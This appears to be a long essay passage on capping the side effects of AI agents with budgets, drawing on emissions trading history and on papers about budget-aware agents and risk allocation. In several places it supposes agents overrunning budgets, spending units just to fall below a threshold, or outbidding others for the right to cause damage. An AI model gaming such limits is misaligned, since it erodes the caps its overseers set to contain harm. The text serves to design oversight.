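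In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models doing tasks such as fixing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked it at each turn to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In every environment, every model underestimated its needs more often than it overestimated them. On runs that went on to fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and they typically warned of failure only in the last fifth. An agent with this bias would undervalue its remaining units and use them too early.

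Even so, the warnings were useful. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models that completed the most tasks weren't reliably the best at estimating. Training raised a small model's accuracy at recognising whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

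A bigger budget doesn't necessarily fix poor work. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to package their own abilities as cheap, reusable artifacts, and 21 of 60 runs ended because the budget ran out. When those 21 runs were repeated without the cutoff, some improved substantially, but the number of runs that did clearly worse than the model working without an artifact only fell from 48 to 47.

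### Training agents to stay within a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing code. At every turn, the prompt included the agent's total and remaining budget. Even with this information, the untrained models completed only 19% and 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget. Training that rewarded only task completion helped, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets.

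The researchers then compared ways of scoring runs that went over budget. Every design below scores a success within budget as 1 and a failure within budget as 0. The last column shows the average gap, across budgets, between each design's share of tasks completed within budget and the highest share any design achieved at that budget.

| Design | Success over budget | Failure over budget | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
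|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | run stops at the limit | run stops at the limit | 7.56 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 0 | 2.92 |

Dual lowers the score according to how large the overrun is and how often the agent exceeds that particular budget. It handles each budget separately because, under a single limit on the average, an agent could break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Gate-Neg generally kept the most runs within budget but completed fewer tasks, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty made the agents hesitate near the limit.

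For side effects, that hesitation may be worth having. A company with a hard cap would rather have an unfinished job than one finished by exceeding the cap, and of these designs only Gate-Neg scores the unfinished job higher. But Gate-Neg gives the same −1 to an overrun of one hour as to one of a thousand, so an agent that has already exceeded the limit has no reason to prevent further damage. A better impact budget would probably combine Gate-Neg's ranking with a penalty that grows with the overrun.

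The trained agents adapted to their budgets. With 10 steps, the larger model under Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about 1.5 when it had 32 steps. Agents trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step regardless of the budget. The improvements carried over to budgets the agents hadn't seen in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. Most comparisons relied on a single training run per design, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

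Gate did better than Trunc partly because its agents could learn from runs that went over the limit. When the limit is on side effects, developers could safely allow such runs only in a simulation. If some training has to happen where damage is real, they could start with a small budget and raise it gradually. When Sootla and colleagues tried this with simulated robots, it appeared to reduce overruns during training.

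Even after training, the language-model agents sometimes exceeded their budgets, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. AI companies already offer both advisory and enforced limits on computing costs. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit, in which the model sees a countdown of tokens and uses it to prioritise its work. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced limit that pauses an agent's session when its spending reaches a cap. The files and conversation stay intact, and the user can raise the cap so the agent can continue. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) shows how to reserve the maximum cost of a model's reply before requesting it, return any unused amount, and stop before a request that the balance might not cover.

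The company's ledger could reserve hours in the same way, although it is much harder to put an upper limit on the damage from a batch of merges than on the cost of a reply. Pausing is also messier when a job changes the world, because customers whose records are half copied still can't log in, even if the agent's files are intact. The ledger should therefore stop ordinary work while the agent still has enough hours for an orderly handover. For the merging subagent, that could mean reserving 6 of its last 10 hours.

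## Saving, borrowing and resetting between periods

The company could give its agents 10 hours a day for ten days instead of 100 hours for the whole records job. It would then have to decide what happens to hours left unused at midnight, and whether an agent that needs 15 hours on Tuesday may borrow 5 from Wednesday.

Emissions trading systems face the same choice at the end of every compliance period, the interval after which emitters must hand in allowances to cover their emissions. Keeping unused allowances for a later period is called banking, and using a later period's allowances now is called borrowing. ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023) reports that most established systems allow banking, sometimes up to a limit, while most ban borrowing or allow only a little. Emitters can choose when to emit within a compliance period, so one long period has the same effect as free banking and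 borrowing between several short ones. The company's original budget, 100 hours at any time over ten days, worked this way.

### The worst that each rule allows

Errors often do more harm when they happen close together, so it matters which rule the company picks. Staff can answer a few calls about a dead link between other tasks, but when hundreds of customers call on the same morning, those customers wait, call again and complain. The choice of rule would make no difference if the errors took 100 hours to repair regardless of when they happened.

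Suppose the harm done in a day, measured in points, equals the square of the units used that day. An agent that uses 10 units every day then does 10 × 10² = 1,000 points of harm over the ten-day job, while an agent that saves all 100 units for the last day does 100² = 10,000.

| Rule, with 10 new units a day | Most units in one day | Greatest possible harm in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Unused units expire at midnight | 10 | 1,000 |
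| Unlimited saving | 100 | 10,000 |
| At most 20 saved units carried into the next day | 30 | 2,800 |
| Half of all saved units lost every night | about 20 | 1,125 |
| Borrowing without interest | 100 | 10,000 |
| Borrowing at 10% interest a day | about 68 | about 4,570 |

Under the ceiling of 20, the worst an agent can do is use 30 units every third day. Network engineers limit data traffic with the same rule, called a token bucket. It ensures that the agent can use at most 20 + 10t units in any run of t days. Losing half the savings every night keeps the harm even lower, but it discourages saving so much that the rule is close to simple expiry.

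The company could also allow unlimited saving and add a daily maximum. With a maximum of 20 units, the worst case is five days at 20, which does 2,000 points of harm. A cautious agent still keeps everything it saves.

### Why free borrowing brings harm forward

Firms have a reason to emit early even when their total emissions are fixed. Money set aside for next year's cuts earns interest in the meantime, so delaying a cut makes it cheaper. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, modelled firms that can move allowances freely between periods and found that in many cases they emit too much at first and too little later.

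Suppose a firm would emit 150 tonnes a year without a limit and receives 100 allowances a year for ten years. The first tonne it cuts in any year costs €1, the second €2, and so on. If it can neither save nor borrow, it cuts 50 tonnes every year. If it can borrow freely and the interest rate is 10%, the cost of the last tonne cut rises by 10% a year under its cheapest schedule. It therefore cuts 31 tonnes in the first year and 74 in the tenth, and its emissions fall from 119 tonnes to 76.

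If a tonne does the same harm in any year, the even schedule is better for everyone else. Kling and Rubin's remedy is to charge interest in allowances. A firm that borrows one tonne must repay 1.1 tonnes a year later, which cancels what it gains by waiting.

Firms that know the limit will tighten may prefer saving to borrowing. In *Intertemporal Emissions Trading*, Feenstra and Padrón-Fumero analyse a firm whose emission standard becomes strict at the end of a programme, and find that trading across time leads it to invest in cleaner production earlier.

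Paul Leiby and Jonathan Rubin extended the theory in 2001 to pollution that does two kinds of damage. Flow damage depends on how much firms emit in the current period, as with smoke that irritates people's lungs that day. Stock damage depends on how much has built up, as with carbon dioxide. They showed that a regulator can bring about the best schedule by setting the right total and the right exchange rate between periods. For two neighbouring periods, the exchange rate comes to

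units repaid next period per unit borrowed now = (1 + r) × H₁ / H₂.

H₁ is the total harm from one more unit used now, including later harm while the effect lasts. H₂ is the same for a unit used next period, and r is the borrower's interest rate per period. If H₁ and H₂ are equal, the borrower owes 1 + r units next period for each unit it borrows now, as in Kling and Rubin's remedy. If a unit would do more harm next period, perhaps because the repair staff will be on holiday, the borrower owes less than that, and possibly less than it borrowed.

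For pure stock damage, the interest on a borrowed unit is roughly

(harm per period from a unit already present / all the discounted harm it has still to do) − share that disappears per period.

Wrong merges work like this if late repairs take longer. Say staff repair all errors after the last of ten days, and each repair takes 30 minutes plus 3 minutes for every day the error has stood. An error from the first day takes 60 minutes to repair, and one from the second takes 57. Interest on money hardly matters over ten days, so r is zero. Whoever borrows one error's worth of allowance from the second day should therefore repay 60/57, or about 1.05. The second formula also gives 5%, because 3/57 is about 0.05 and nothing disappears.

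This correction is needed only if the ledger charges the same for both errors. If it already charges 60 minutes for the first and 57 for the second, those charges include the exchange rate, and adding interest would count the delay twice.

An agent may prefer earlier rewards even if it has no money to earn interest on, because developers often apply a discount factor to its rewards. A factor of 0.9 per day has the same effect as a daily interest rate of 11%, so the agent would borrow for the same reason as Kling and Rubin's firms. The developer could raise the factor to 1 instead of charging interest.

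Adding interest to savings is riskier than charging it on debts. At 10% a day, an agent that saved everything until the last day would have 159 units to use, although the company had decided to accept only 100 hours of repairs. When the cap reflects a real limit on what people can repair, savings shouldn't grow.

### What happened in three markets

The EU ran its emissions trading system as a trial from 2005 to 2007, and companies couldn't carry leftover allowances into the next phase. In April 2006 an allowance cost about €30. Then the first verified figures showed that governments had issued about 4% more allowances for 2005 than companies had needed, and the price roughly halved within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was a few cents, while allowances for 2008, which belonged to the next phase, cost more than €20.

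Governments caused the surplus by issuing too much, but the expiry date made a small surplus worthless. In the last year of the trial, the limit gave companies almost no reason to cut anything. One advantage of the ban on saving was that the next phase began without the surplus.

The United States made the opposite choice for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages lungs. From 1995, power plants could save as many allowances as they liked but could not borrow any. The first phase covered the dirtiest generating units, and their owners knew that the emissions limit would tighten in 2000. In 1995 these units emitted 5.3 million tons and had allowances for 8.7 million. By the end of 1999 their owners had saved about 11.6 million allowances, about 30% of all those issued.

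From 2000, plants used these savings to emit more than each year's new allowances covered. That year they emitted 11.2 million tons, against new allowances for about 10 million. People had breathed cleaner air for five years in exchange for a slower decline in emissions afterwards, and plants didn't use all the savings at once. The right to save only partly explains the early cuts. Cheaper rail freight had also made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive to many plants, and some would have cut their emissions anyway.

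RECLAIM, a market that opened in the Los Angeles area in 1994, limits nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. Its credits were good for a single year, partly because regulators feared that companies would use several years of savings in one smoggy season. Credits were plentiful for most of the 1990s, and the unused ones expired. In 2000 an electricity crisis made local power plants run far more than planned. They had no saved credits, and many hadn't installed pollution controls. The average price of credits for use in 2000 rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000, and emissions exceeded the cap. In 2001 the regulators took the large power plants out of the market and let them pay $15,000 for each excess ton instead.

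Savings would have reduced this spike but probably not prevented it, because the limit was becoming tight just then and many firms had put off buying equipment. RECLAIM's regulators avoided the burst of pollution they had feared, but a different one occurred because the limit had no reserve and failed in its first emergency.

An expiring budget also gives people a reason to use up what they have, as it does for agents on the last day of a job. In 2017 the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that US federal agencies, whose budgets mostly expire in September, spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week. IT projects bought at the end of the year were also of lower quality.

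### Europe's reserve for unused allowances

After the trial, the EU let companies save unused allowances without limit, and too many soon built up. The 2008 financial crisis cut production, and companies also covered some of their emissions with credits from projects abroad. By 2012 they held 1,750 million unused allowances, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This surplus equalled nearly a year's emissions, and much of it came from the recession rather than from efforts to pollute less. Unlimited banking carried the effects of one bad year into the following decade, a risk that ICAP describes.

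The EU's answer was the market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019. Every year the European Commission counts the unused allowances in circulation, and the count determines how many new ones governments may auction over the following twelve months:

- Above 1,096 million, governments hold back 24% of the count and put it in the reserve.
- Between 833 and 1,096 million, they hold back the excess over 833 million.
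- Below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million.

The count for 2024 was 1,148 million, so 275.5 million allowances were due to go into the reserve, according to a European Commission notice. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives 1,023 million for 2025, which means 190.5 million go into the reserve. The reserve reduces the next issue of allowances, and companies keep all the allowances they saved.

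This count leaves out allowances that governments hold. The think tank Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) estimates the wider surplus, including the reserve and the stock set aside for new factories, at 1,902 million allowances in early 2026, or 1.7 times 2025 emissions.

Newell, Pizer and Zhang showed that a market with saving can produce the same results as a price on emissions if the regulator adjusts each period's new allowances based on the previous period's emissions and prices. The EU's reserve doesn't respond to prices, so it resembles their design only loosely.

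Moving allowances into a reserve delays emissions but doesn't prevent them, because the reserve may release the allowances later. So since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances the reserve holds above a threshold. According to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026), the threshold was at first the number of allowances auctioned in the previous year, and has been fixed at 400 million since 2024. By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances, more than two years of emissions at the current rate.

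In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances altogether. It argued that the old surplus was gone, that allowances would become scarce from the mid-2030s, and that a larger reserve could then steady the market. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that governments and Parliament agreed on 20 October to keep cancellation but raise the threshold to 700 million. They also agreed to consider gradually lowering the threshold as part of the wider reform that includes the July cap proposal.

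Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The Council's representative had already committed to accepting Parliament's text, which takes effect on the third day after publication.

The date matters because cancellation happens every 1 January. The reserve held 400 million allowances after the last cancellation and, by a rough estimate, will have taken in 250 million more during 2026. The EU would cancel those 250 million on 1 January 2027 under the old threshold, but none if the new threshold is in force by then. Each remaining allowance permits a tonne of emissions, so the EU is increasing both its emergency supply and its possible total emissions.

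A company could copy the first part of this design. For example, it could issue 50 new units a week, but reduce that number by a quarter of its agents' total savings whenever those savings exceed 100 units. With 120 units saved, the agents would get only 20 new ones. But a sudden threshold gives agents a reason to use units just to get below it. Agents with 101 units saved could use 2 of them just before the count and receive 50 new units instead of about 25.

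The EU had a similar jump at 833 million until a 2023 reform added the middle band, in which the amount held back rises smoothly from zero. It has since made a similar change to the reserve for its second carbon market, which covers buildings and road transport and opens in 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that ministers approved a more gradual release of allowances to avoid sudden shifts at a fixed threshold. Two years before the market opens, they also extended the reserve beyond 2030, which suggests that a rule's expiry date isn't very reliable either.

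### Borrowers that may not exist next week

Governments struggle to judge which firms will repay what they borrow, and ICAP warns that the least solvent firms are likely to want to borrow most. An agent is less likely to repay than most firms, because the company may replace the merging subagent with a newer model on Thursday, or the coordinator may shut it down as soon as its batch is finished.

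If an agent's debt disappears when the agent does, and there is a 10% chance of this each day, the company has only a 35% chance of collecting a unit due in ten days. It would have to demand 2.9 units for every one it lent to break even on average. The agents that survived would cover the losses from those that didn't, and an agent whose objective ends with its own run would lose nothing by agreeing to a rate, however high.

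The ledger should therefore record the debt against the principal and deduct it from the later day's allowance as soon as the agent borrows. If an agent borrows 5 of Wednesday's 10 hours on Tuesday, whichever agent works on Wednesday has 5 left. This is safe within the ten-day job as long as the later day keeps enough for an orderly stop, because the company has already approved all 100 hours. Borrowing from a job that nobody has approved yet in effect raises the cap, so the company should treat it as an exception, with an approver and a reason.

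Borrowers may press for relief even from a properly recorded debt. ICAP points out that companies in debt have an interest in lobbying governments for weaker targets, or for an end to emissions trading, to reduce or cancel what they owe. In the records job, the pressure would come from the project's leader, who on the ninth day still has work to finish after earlier borrowing has used up the allowance.

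A short-lived subagent also lacks a firm's reason to save. A firm owns its allowances and will still be there to use or sell them, but a subagent that stops tonight gains nothing from leaving units for tomorrow's subagent. The evidence from the sulphur dioxide market is therefore of little use for predicting whether agents would hold back. The saving would have to come from a coordinator scored on the whole job, or from the ledger.

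A more basic objection to letting agents save over long periods is that the company based its cap on the hours its repair staff could spare, and those hours can't be stored. If the agents have a quiet August, staff spend the spare time on other work. If the agents then start September with two months' allowance, they would be allowed to do twice as much damage as anyone has time to repair. Companies in the EU saved up emissions allowances in much the same way during a recession, but the objection applies less to them because the year in which a tonne is emitted makes little difference to the atmosphere.

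A change of model makes old savings even less reliable. If the company set its charges by watching one model, and a new model makes errors that take twice as long to find, 50 saved units may now represent 100 hours of repairs. Recalculating the charges before the new model spends from the balance would correct this.

### Harm that continues after every reset

Renewing a budget has the opposite weakness, because earlier use stops counting after each renewal. An allowance of 10 hours a day permits 3,650 hours of repair work a year. An agent with a small permanent fault, such as a matching rule that confuses fathers and sons who share a name, might use 6 hours every day and never reach the limit. After three months it would have caused about 540 hours of repairs, nearly five times the 110 hours the company had to spare. Turner's design has the same weakness between epochs.

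Resets also allow a burst at the boundary. An agent can use 10 units just before midnight and another 10 just after, which is two days' allowance in a few minutes. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the agent's use over the last 24 hours. It doesn't help with the slow fault, because each charge drops out of the count after a day.

Restarts can act as unplanned resets. If an agent's 10-unit allowance is tied to the running program, and the program crashes and restarts five times in a day, the agent gets the full allowance six times. Tying the allowance to the principal and the calendar instead prevents this.

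To catch slow harm, the company needs a second limit over a longer period. It might allow 10 hours in any 24, and 100 in any three months. The longer limit would stop the faulty matching rule on its seventeenth day. The agent would still do more than two weeks of damage, so somebody should also check the trend, because a steady six hours a day looks more like a fault than bad luck.

### Which rule suits which effect

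Budgets for effects that fade don't need periods. For the copying subagent's temporary files, the ledger can match the nightly clean-up by returning a tenth of the missing allowance every night. If the subagent fills all 50 gigabytes of the disk's spare room on Monday, it gets 5 back by Tuesday and about 26 after a week. It can't save up more than 50, because that is all the spare room the disk has. A daily reset to 50 would be wrong, since most of Monday's files are still there on Tuesday.

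Expiry or a low ceiling on savings suits harm that is worse when it comes all at once, such as a wave of calls after a faulty mailing. Expiry is safer when the agent's objective gives it a reason to leave units unused, such as the small penalty for every hour used. Without that penalty, a ceiling is probably better, because an agent that can save some of its units has less reason to use them up at midnight. In either case, RECLAIM is a good argument for keeping a small emergency stock with a person instead of with the agents.

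Wrong merges are lasting but repairable, so units can be saved and borrowed at one to one within the period over which staff can reschedule their own hours, with a daily maximum to slow a sudden failure. Unused units should expire at the end of that period, because the staff hours backing them are gone. Unrepaired errors should carry over. If 40 hours of repairs are still waiting when the next three months begin, the new allowance should be 40 hours smaller, much as the EU reduces its next issue when too much is left over from the last.

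The budget for leaks, which the company capped at five people, shouldn't renew on a schedule, because a leaked address stays leaked. If it renewed every ten days, the agents could expose more than 180 people a year without exceeding their limit. After the fifth leak, agents should be blocked from handling addresses until a named person has reviewed what went wrong and agreed to accept more leaks.

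## Dividing the total among subtasks and agents

The records company also has to decide how many of its 100 hours to allot to each subtask. Every hour allotted to merging leaves one less for copying and emailing.

### Making the last hour equally valuable

Suppose the coordinator knows that an allowance of x hours is worth √x points in emailing, 2√x in copying and 3√x in merging. Because of the square root, each extra hour adds less than the one before, as would happen if agents started with the safest actions and moved on to riskier ones.

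With equal shares of about 33 hours, one more hour would add 0.09 points in emailing and 0.26 in merging. Moving an hour from emailing to merging therefore gains about 0.17 points. The coordinator should keep moving hours until the last one is worth the same everywhere. If a subtask's value is a√x, its last hour is worth a / (2√x), so the best division is

hours for a subtask = 100 × a² / (1² + 2² + 3²).

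This gives about 7 hours to emailing, 29 to copying and 64 to merging. The total value is 37.4 points, compared with 34.6 for equal shares. The last hour adds about 0.19 points in every subtask, which is the budget's shadow price.

The gain is only 8%, and it depends on knowing which subtask is which. If the coordinator confused emailing with merging and gave them each other's shares, the total would fall to 26.7 points, far below the total from equal shares. A company that hasn't yet learned where hours are most useful could reasonably start with equal shares. The gain from the best division would be larger if the subtasks differed more. With values of √x, √x and 10√x, it beats equal shares by 46%.

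Some subtasks should get no budget. If even the first hour of budget for emailing would add less value than the last hour given to other subtasks, the emailing subagent should take only actions that use none of the budget.

### Planning each subtask for every possible budget

A coordinator rarely has a formula for these values, so it has to calculate them. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) does this for an advertiser with one budget and many customers. Each customer moves between states, such as searching for a product or losing interest, partly in response to the ads. The customers don't influence one another, so only the shared budget connects them.

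Boutilier and Lu plan for one customer at a time, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of customers and makes joint planning infeasible. They solve each customer's problem for every possible budget, which produces a list of useful budget levels and the best expected value at each. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly chooses the budget increase that adds the most expected value per unit.

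For the records job, the combined list might look like this:

| Next step | Extra hours | Extra points | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge exact duplicates | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Copy the records | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Email confirmed addresses | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Also merge likely duplicates | 15 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Also email unconfirmed addresses | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

With 50 hours to divide, the algorithm selects the first four steps. With 40, it selects the first three and has 5 hours left for the fourth, which needs 15, so it selects the fourth with a probability of one third. The average is then exactly 40 hours, but the actual total is either 35 or 50, so a company with a hard cap can't accept the risk.

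Without the gamble, the greedy rule can go wrong. Suppose 10 hours remain, one step yields 6 points for 6 hours, and another yields 9 points for 10 hours. The greedy rule picks the first because it yields more per hour, which leaves too little time for the second, better step. For indivisible steps, a planner can use branch and bound. It groups the possible divisions, calculates an upper limit on what each group could achieve, and discards any group whose limit is below a result it has already found. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) uses this method to divide a cost limit among the activities in a plan.

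Boutilier and Lu tested their method of dividing a budget on 1,000 simulated customers in different states. It earned 8% to 13% more than equal shares did, depending on the size of the budget. On a larger model built from a real advertiser's records, the advantage was at most 6.5%.

The limit holds only on average, and the simulated advertiser exceeded its total budget in 13 of 30 runs, once by 11.7%. Trying to prevent this by holding each customer to a fixed share earned only a third to a half as much when all 1,000 customers started in the same state, because a customer who became interested might need far more than the average while another's share went unused. Dividing the remaining budget again at every step kept all 100 runs within the total, and the value was about the same as with the average limit or slightly higher.

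The larger model gave the opposite result. Fixed shares barely reduced the value, while repeated division lowered it by 10% to 12%. Ads had little influence on the customers in that model, so responding to what each one did gained less. The records job probably resembles the first case, since one bad matching rule could suddenly change how many hours merging needs. The coordinator should therefore reconsider the shares after each batch.

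All this assumes that somebody can model each subtask in advance. If not, the planner has to learn the values by trying different divisions of the budget. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) includes such a learning algorithm with a "no-regret" guarantee, which generally means that the average loss from not knowing the best choice shrinks towards zero. When a trial can damage real customer records, the company would want to learn from past jobs or simulations first.

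The subtasks also have to be independent apart from sharing the budget, and in the records job they aren't. If the merging subagent combines two people's records, the emailing subagent may write to the wrong person. More careful merging that saves an hour in that subtask can also save an hour in emailing, but a planner that values the subtasks separately won't count the second hour.

### Dividing a small probability

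For a harm that is unacceptable even once, such as deleting the live database, the coordinator has to divide a probability instead of hours. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) presents a method for vehicles and other machines that must stay within safe bounds despite random disturbances. The operator sets one limit, for example on the chance that a racing car hits a wall anywhere between start and finish.

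The method relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if the shares of risk add up to the limit, the whole plan meets it, even when failures tend to happen together, as they might with copies of one model.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Give every constraint an equal share of the permitted risk.
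2. Find the best plan within those shares.
3. Identify the constraints that leave some of their share unused, and take back part of the unused risk.
4. Divide what was taken back equally among the constraints that are holding the plan back.
5. Repeat until the plan stops improving.

In step 3, the new share is α × old share + (1 − α) × actual risk, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the company tolerates a 0.9% chance of deleting the live database, so each of the three subagents starts with 0.3%. The emailing subagent's actual risk is only 0.1%, while the copying and merging subagents are limited by their shares. With α at 0.7, emailing's share drops to 0.24% in the first round, and copying's and merging's shares each rise to 0.33%. If those two remain limited by their shares, the shares approach 0.1% for emailing and 0.4% each for copying and merging.

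Ono and Williams tried the method on 237 random problems with a permitted risk of 5%, and its plans failed 3.8% of the time on average. An older, more cautious method kept failures below 0.001%, but the quantity being minimized was almost four times as high in its plans. The new method never makes a plan worse from one round to the next, though it may stop before reaching the best division of the risk.

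In another test, with a permitted risk of 3%, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that equal shares left most of the permitted risk unused, while repeated reallocation used nearly all of it. But reallocation has to start from a workable plan, as *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) points out. If the copying subagent can't do its job with a permitted risk of 0.3%, the algorithm can't start. That paper's alternative moves unused risk from some parts of a plan to the parts that exceed their shares.

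For software agents, the harder problem is estimating the actual risk. Ono and Williams could calculate it because they assumed that disturbances follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a language model deletes a database.

### Deciding the shares before or during the work

*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys planning methods for agents that share a resource. The methods differ mainly in whether they divide the resource in advance or while the agents work. Agents with fixed shares don't need to communicate, so a network failure can't cause them to exceed the total. But the planner has to choose the shares when it has the least information, and an agent may end up with units it can't use.

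Under a hard limit, fixed shares also reserve more of the budget than agents will probably need, because each share must cover the most its agent could use. If merging will probably need 20 hours but could need 60, its share has to be 60. Finding the best shares can take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Shares are much easier to compute when the limit has to hold only on average, which helps explain why most research had studied limits of that kind, as de Nijs and colleagues found.

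With many agents, a limit on the average might seem safe enough because good and bad luck should cancel out. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2017) uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how safe it is. If n independent agents each use between 0 and c hours, then

chance of exceeding the average total by t hours ≤ exp(−2t² / (n × c²)).

Suppose 20 agents use at most 10 hours each, and their total averages 80 hours. The formula guarantees only that the chance of exceeding 100 hours is below 67%. With 100 agents that use at most 2 hours each and the same average total, that limit falls to 14%. The true chance is often much lower, but the guarantee applies only if the agents are independent, which copies of one model are unlikely to be.

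### Shares for agents with different principals

A coordinator can move hours between subagents because they work for one company, but agents that work for different companies have conflicting claims. Suppose a hosting provider's recovery team can spare 100 hours a month, and the agents of three customers, a bakery chain, a hotel group and a retailer, cause work for it. To these customers, x hours are worth √x, 2√x and 3√x thousand euros, respectively. Last year the bakery's careless agents caused half of the repairs and the retailer's caused a fifth.

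| Basis for the shares | Bakery | Hotels | Retailer | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 50 | 30 | 20 | €31,440 |
| Equal shares | 33 | 33 | 33 | €34,640 |
| Need, judged by records held | 10 | 30 | 60 | €37,350 |
| Auction | 7 | 29 | 64 | €37,420 |

Governments have argued over the same options for dividing carbon emissions. The United States emits about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide and has about 4% of its people, while India emits about 8% and has about 18%. If countries divided the 130 billion tonnes that remain in the budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C by current emissions, the United States would get about 17 billion tonnes and India about 10 billion. Dividing it by population would give the United States about 5 billion tonnes, roughly one year of its emissions, and India about 23 billion.

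Supporters of basing shares on past use, or grandfathering, argue that people have built homes, factories and jobs around existing emissions and can't change them quickly. Companies are also more likely to accept a limit that starts from what they do now, and the EU gave out most of its early allowances this way. Critics object that it rewards whoever polluted most. It can also encourage more pollution if companies expect future shares to depend on current emissions. The hosting provider could avoid that incentive by using only records from before it announced the limit, but the bakery would still get the largest share because its agents are the worst.

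Supporters of equal shares of emissions argue that nobody has a better claim to the atmosphere than anyone else. Opponents reply that people in cold or sparsely populated countries need more energy, and that equal shares from now on ignore what rich countries emitted in the past. With software, it is harder to decide what to count, because a company can multiply its agents much faster than a country can grow its population. Equal shares per agent would therefore reward copying. Equal shares per principal are safer, provided that a company can't register as several principals.

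Dividing by need is appealing because poor countries still have to build power stations, roads and hospitals. But governments disagree about what counts as need, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. The hosting provider could instead use something it can check, such as the number of records each customer stores. In the example this comes very close to the best division, but only because the retailer has both the most records and the most valuable use for the hours.

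The provider can run an auction without knowing anyone's needs. At a price of €187 an hour, the three customers together want exactly 100 hours, in the same proportions as the best division among subtasks. They pay €18,700 in total, which the provider could spend on more recovery staff. But bids reflect wealth as well as need, so a small charity could lose to a large retailer whose project matters less. The principals should also set the bids, or at least cap them, because an agent that wrongly values a catastrophe at 100 points would otherwise outbid everyone for the right to cause it.

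Governments can combine these principles. In 2014 the climate scientist Michael Raupach and colleagues compared ways of sharing a carbon quota with the formula

country's share = (1 − w) × share of emissions + w × share of population.

Setting w to 0 gives shares based on current emissions, and setting it to 1 gives equal shares per person. At 0.5, the United States would get about 11 billion of the 130 billion tonnes and India about 17 billion. A related proposal, contraction and convergence, starts from current emissions and moves to equal shares per person by an agreed date.

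One draft framework, *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, applies most of these ideas to what it calls delegation risk, the risk of entrusting work to AI systems. It suggests that a company cap this risk in dollars per month, divide it among teams, let them trade their shares, and lower the cap by 10% a year as safety improves. It gives a line or two of advantages and drawbacks for each principle, but no data, tests or references, and no reason for the 10% figure.

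Its version of sharing by capability also looks wrong for agents. In climate policy, the argument is that rich countries should get smaller budgets because they can afford to cut emissions. The framework similarly gives smaller risk budgets to teams with advanced safety skills and larger ones to early-stage projects. This would allow the teams least able to prevent damage to cause the most, and a team that improved its safety would lose part of its budget.

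### How trading can correct a poor division

If the three customers can trade their shares, the provider doesn't have to find the best division itself. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) shows that, under certain conditions, trading leads to the cheapest way of meeting a limit, whatever the initial shares.

Say the customers start with equal shares. The bakery's last hour is worth €87 to it, while one more would be worth €260 to the retailer. Both gain if the bakery sells the retailer an hour at any price in between. The customers have a reason to keep trading until the last hour is worth €187 to each of them, when the shares are 7, 29 and 64.

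The starting allocation matters less than it seems because an unused hour can always be sold. If the bakery uses an hour it got for free, it gives up the €187 it could have sold that hour for, so the hour costs the bakery as much as it would cost a customer that had to buy one.

The initial shares do determine who gets the money. With equal shares, the bakery earns about €4,900 by selling hours. With shares based on past use, it earns about €8,000, because its agents' past carelessness gives it a larger share. This matters politically because, as VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians* discusses, a government can give allowances to whichever groups it needs to win over without making the limit more expensive to meet. Fankhauser and Hepburn (2009), in *Carbon markets in space and time*, agree that free allowances are valuable enough to affect whether a scheme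 survives politically, but add that the initial division often affects efficiency too.

### When the initial division still matters

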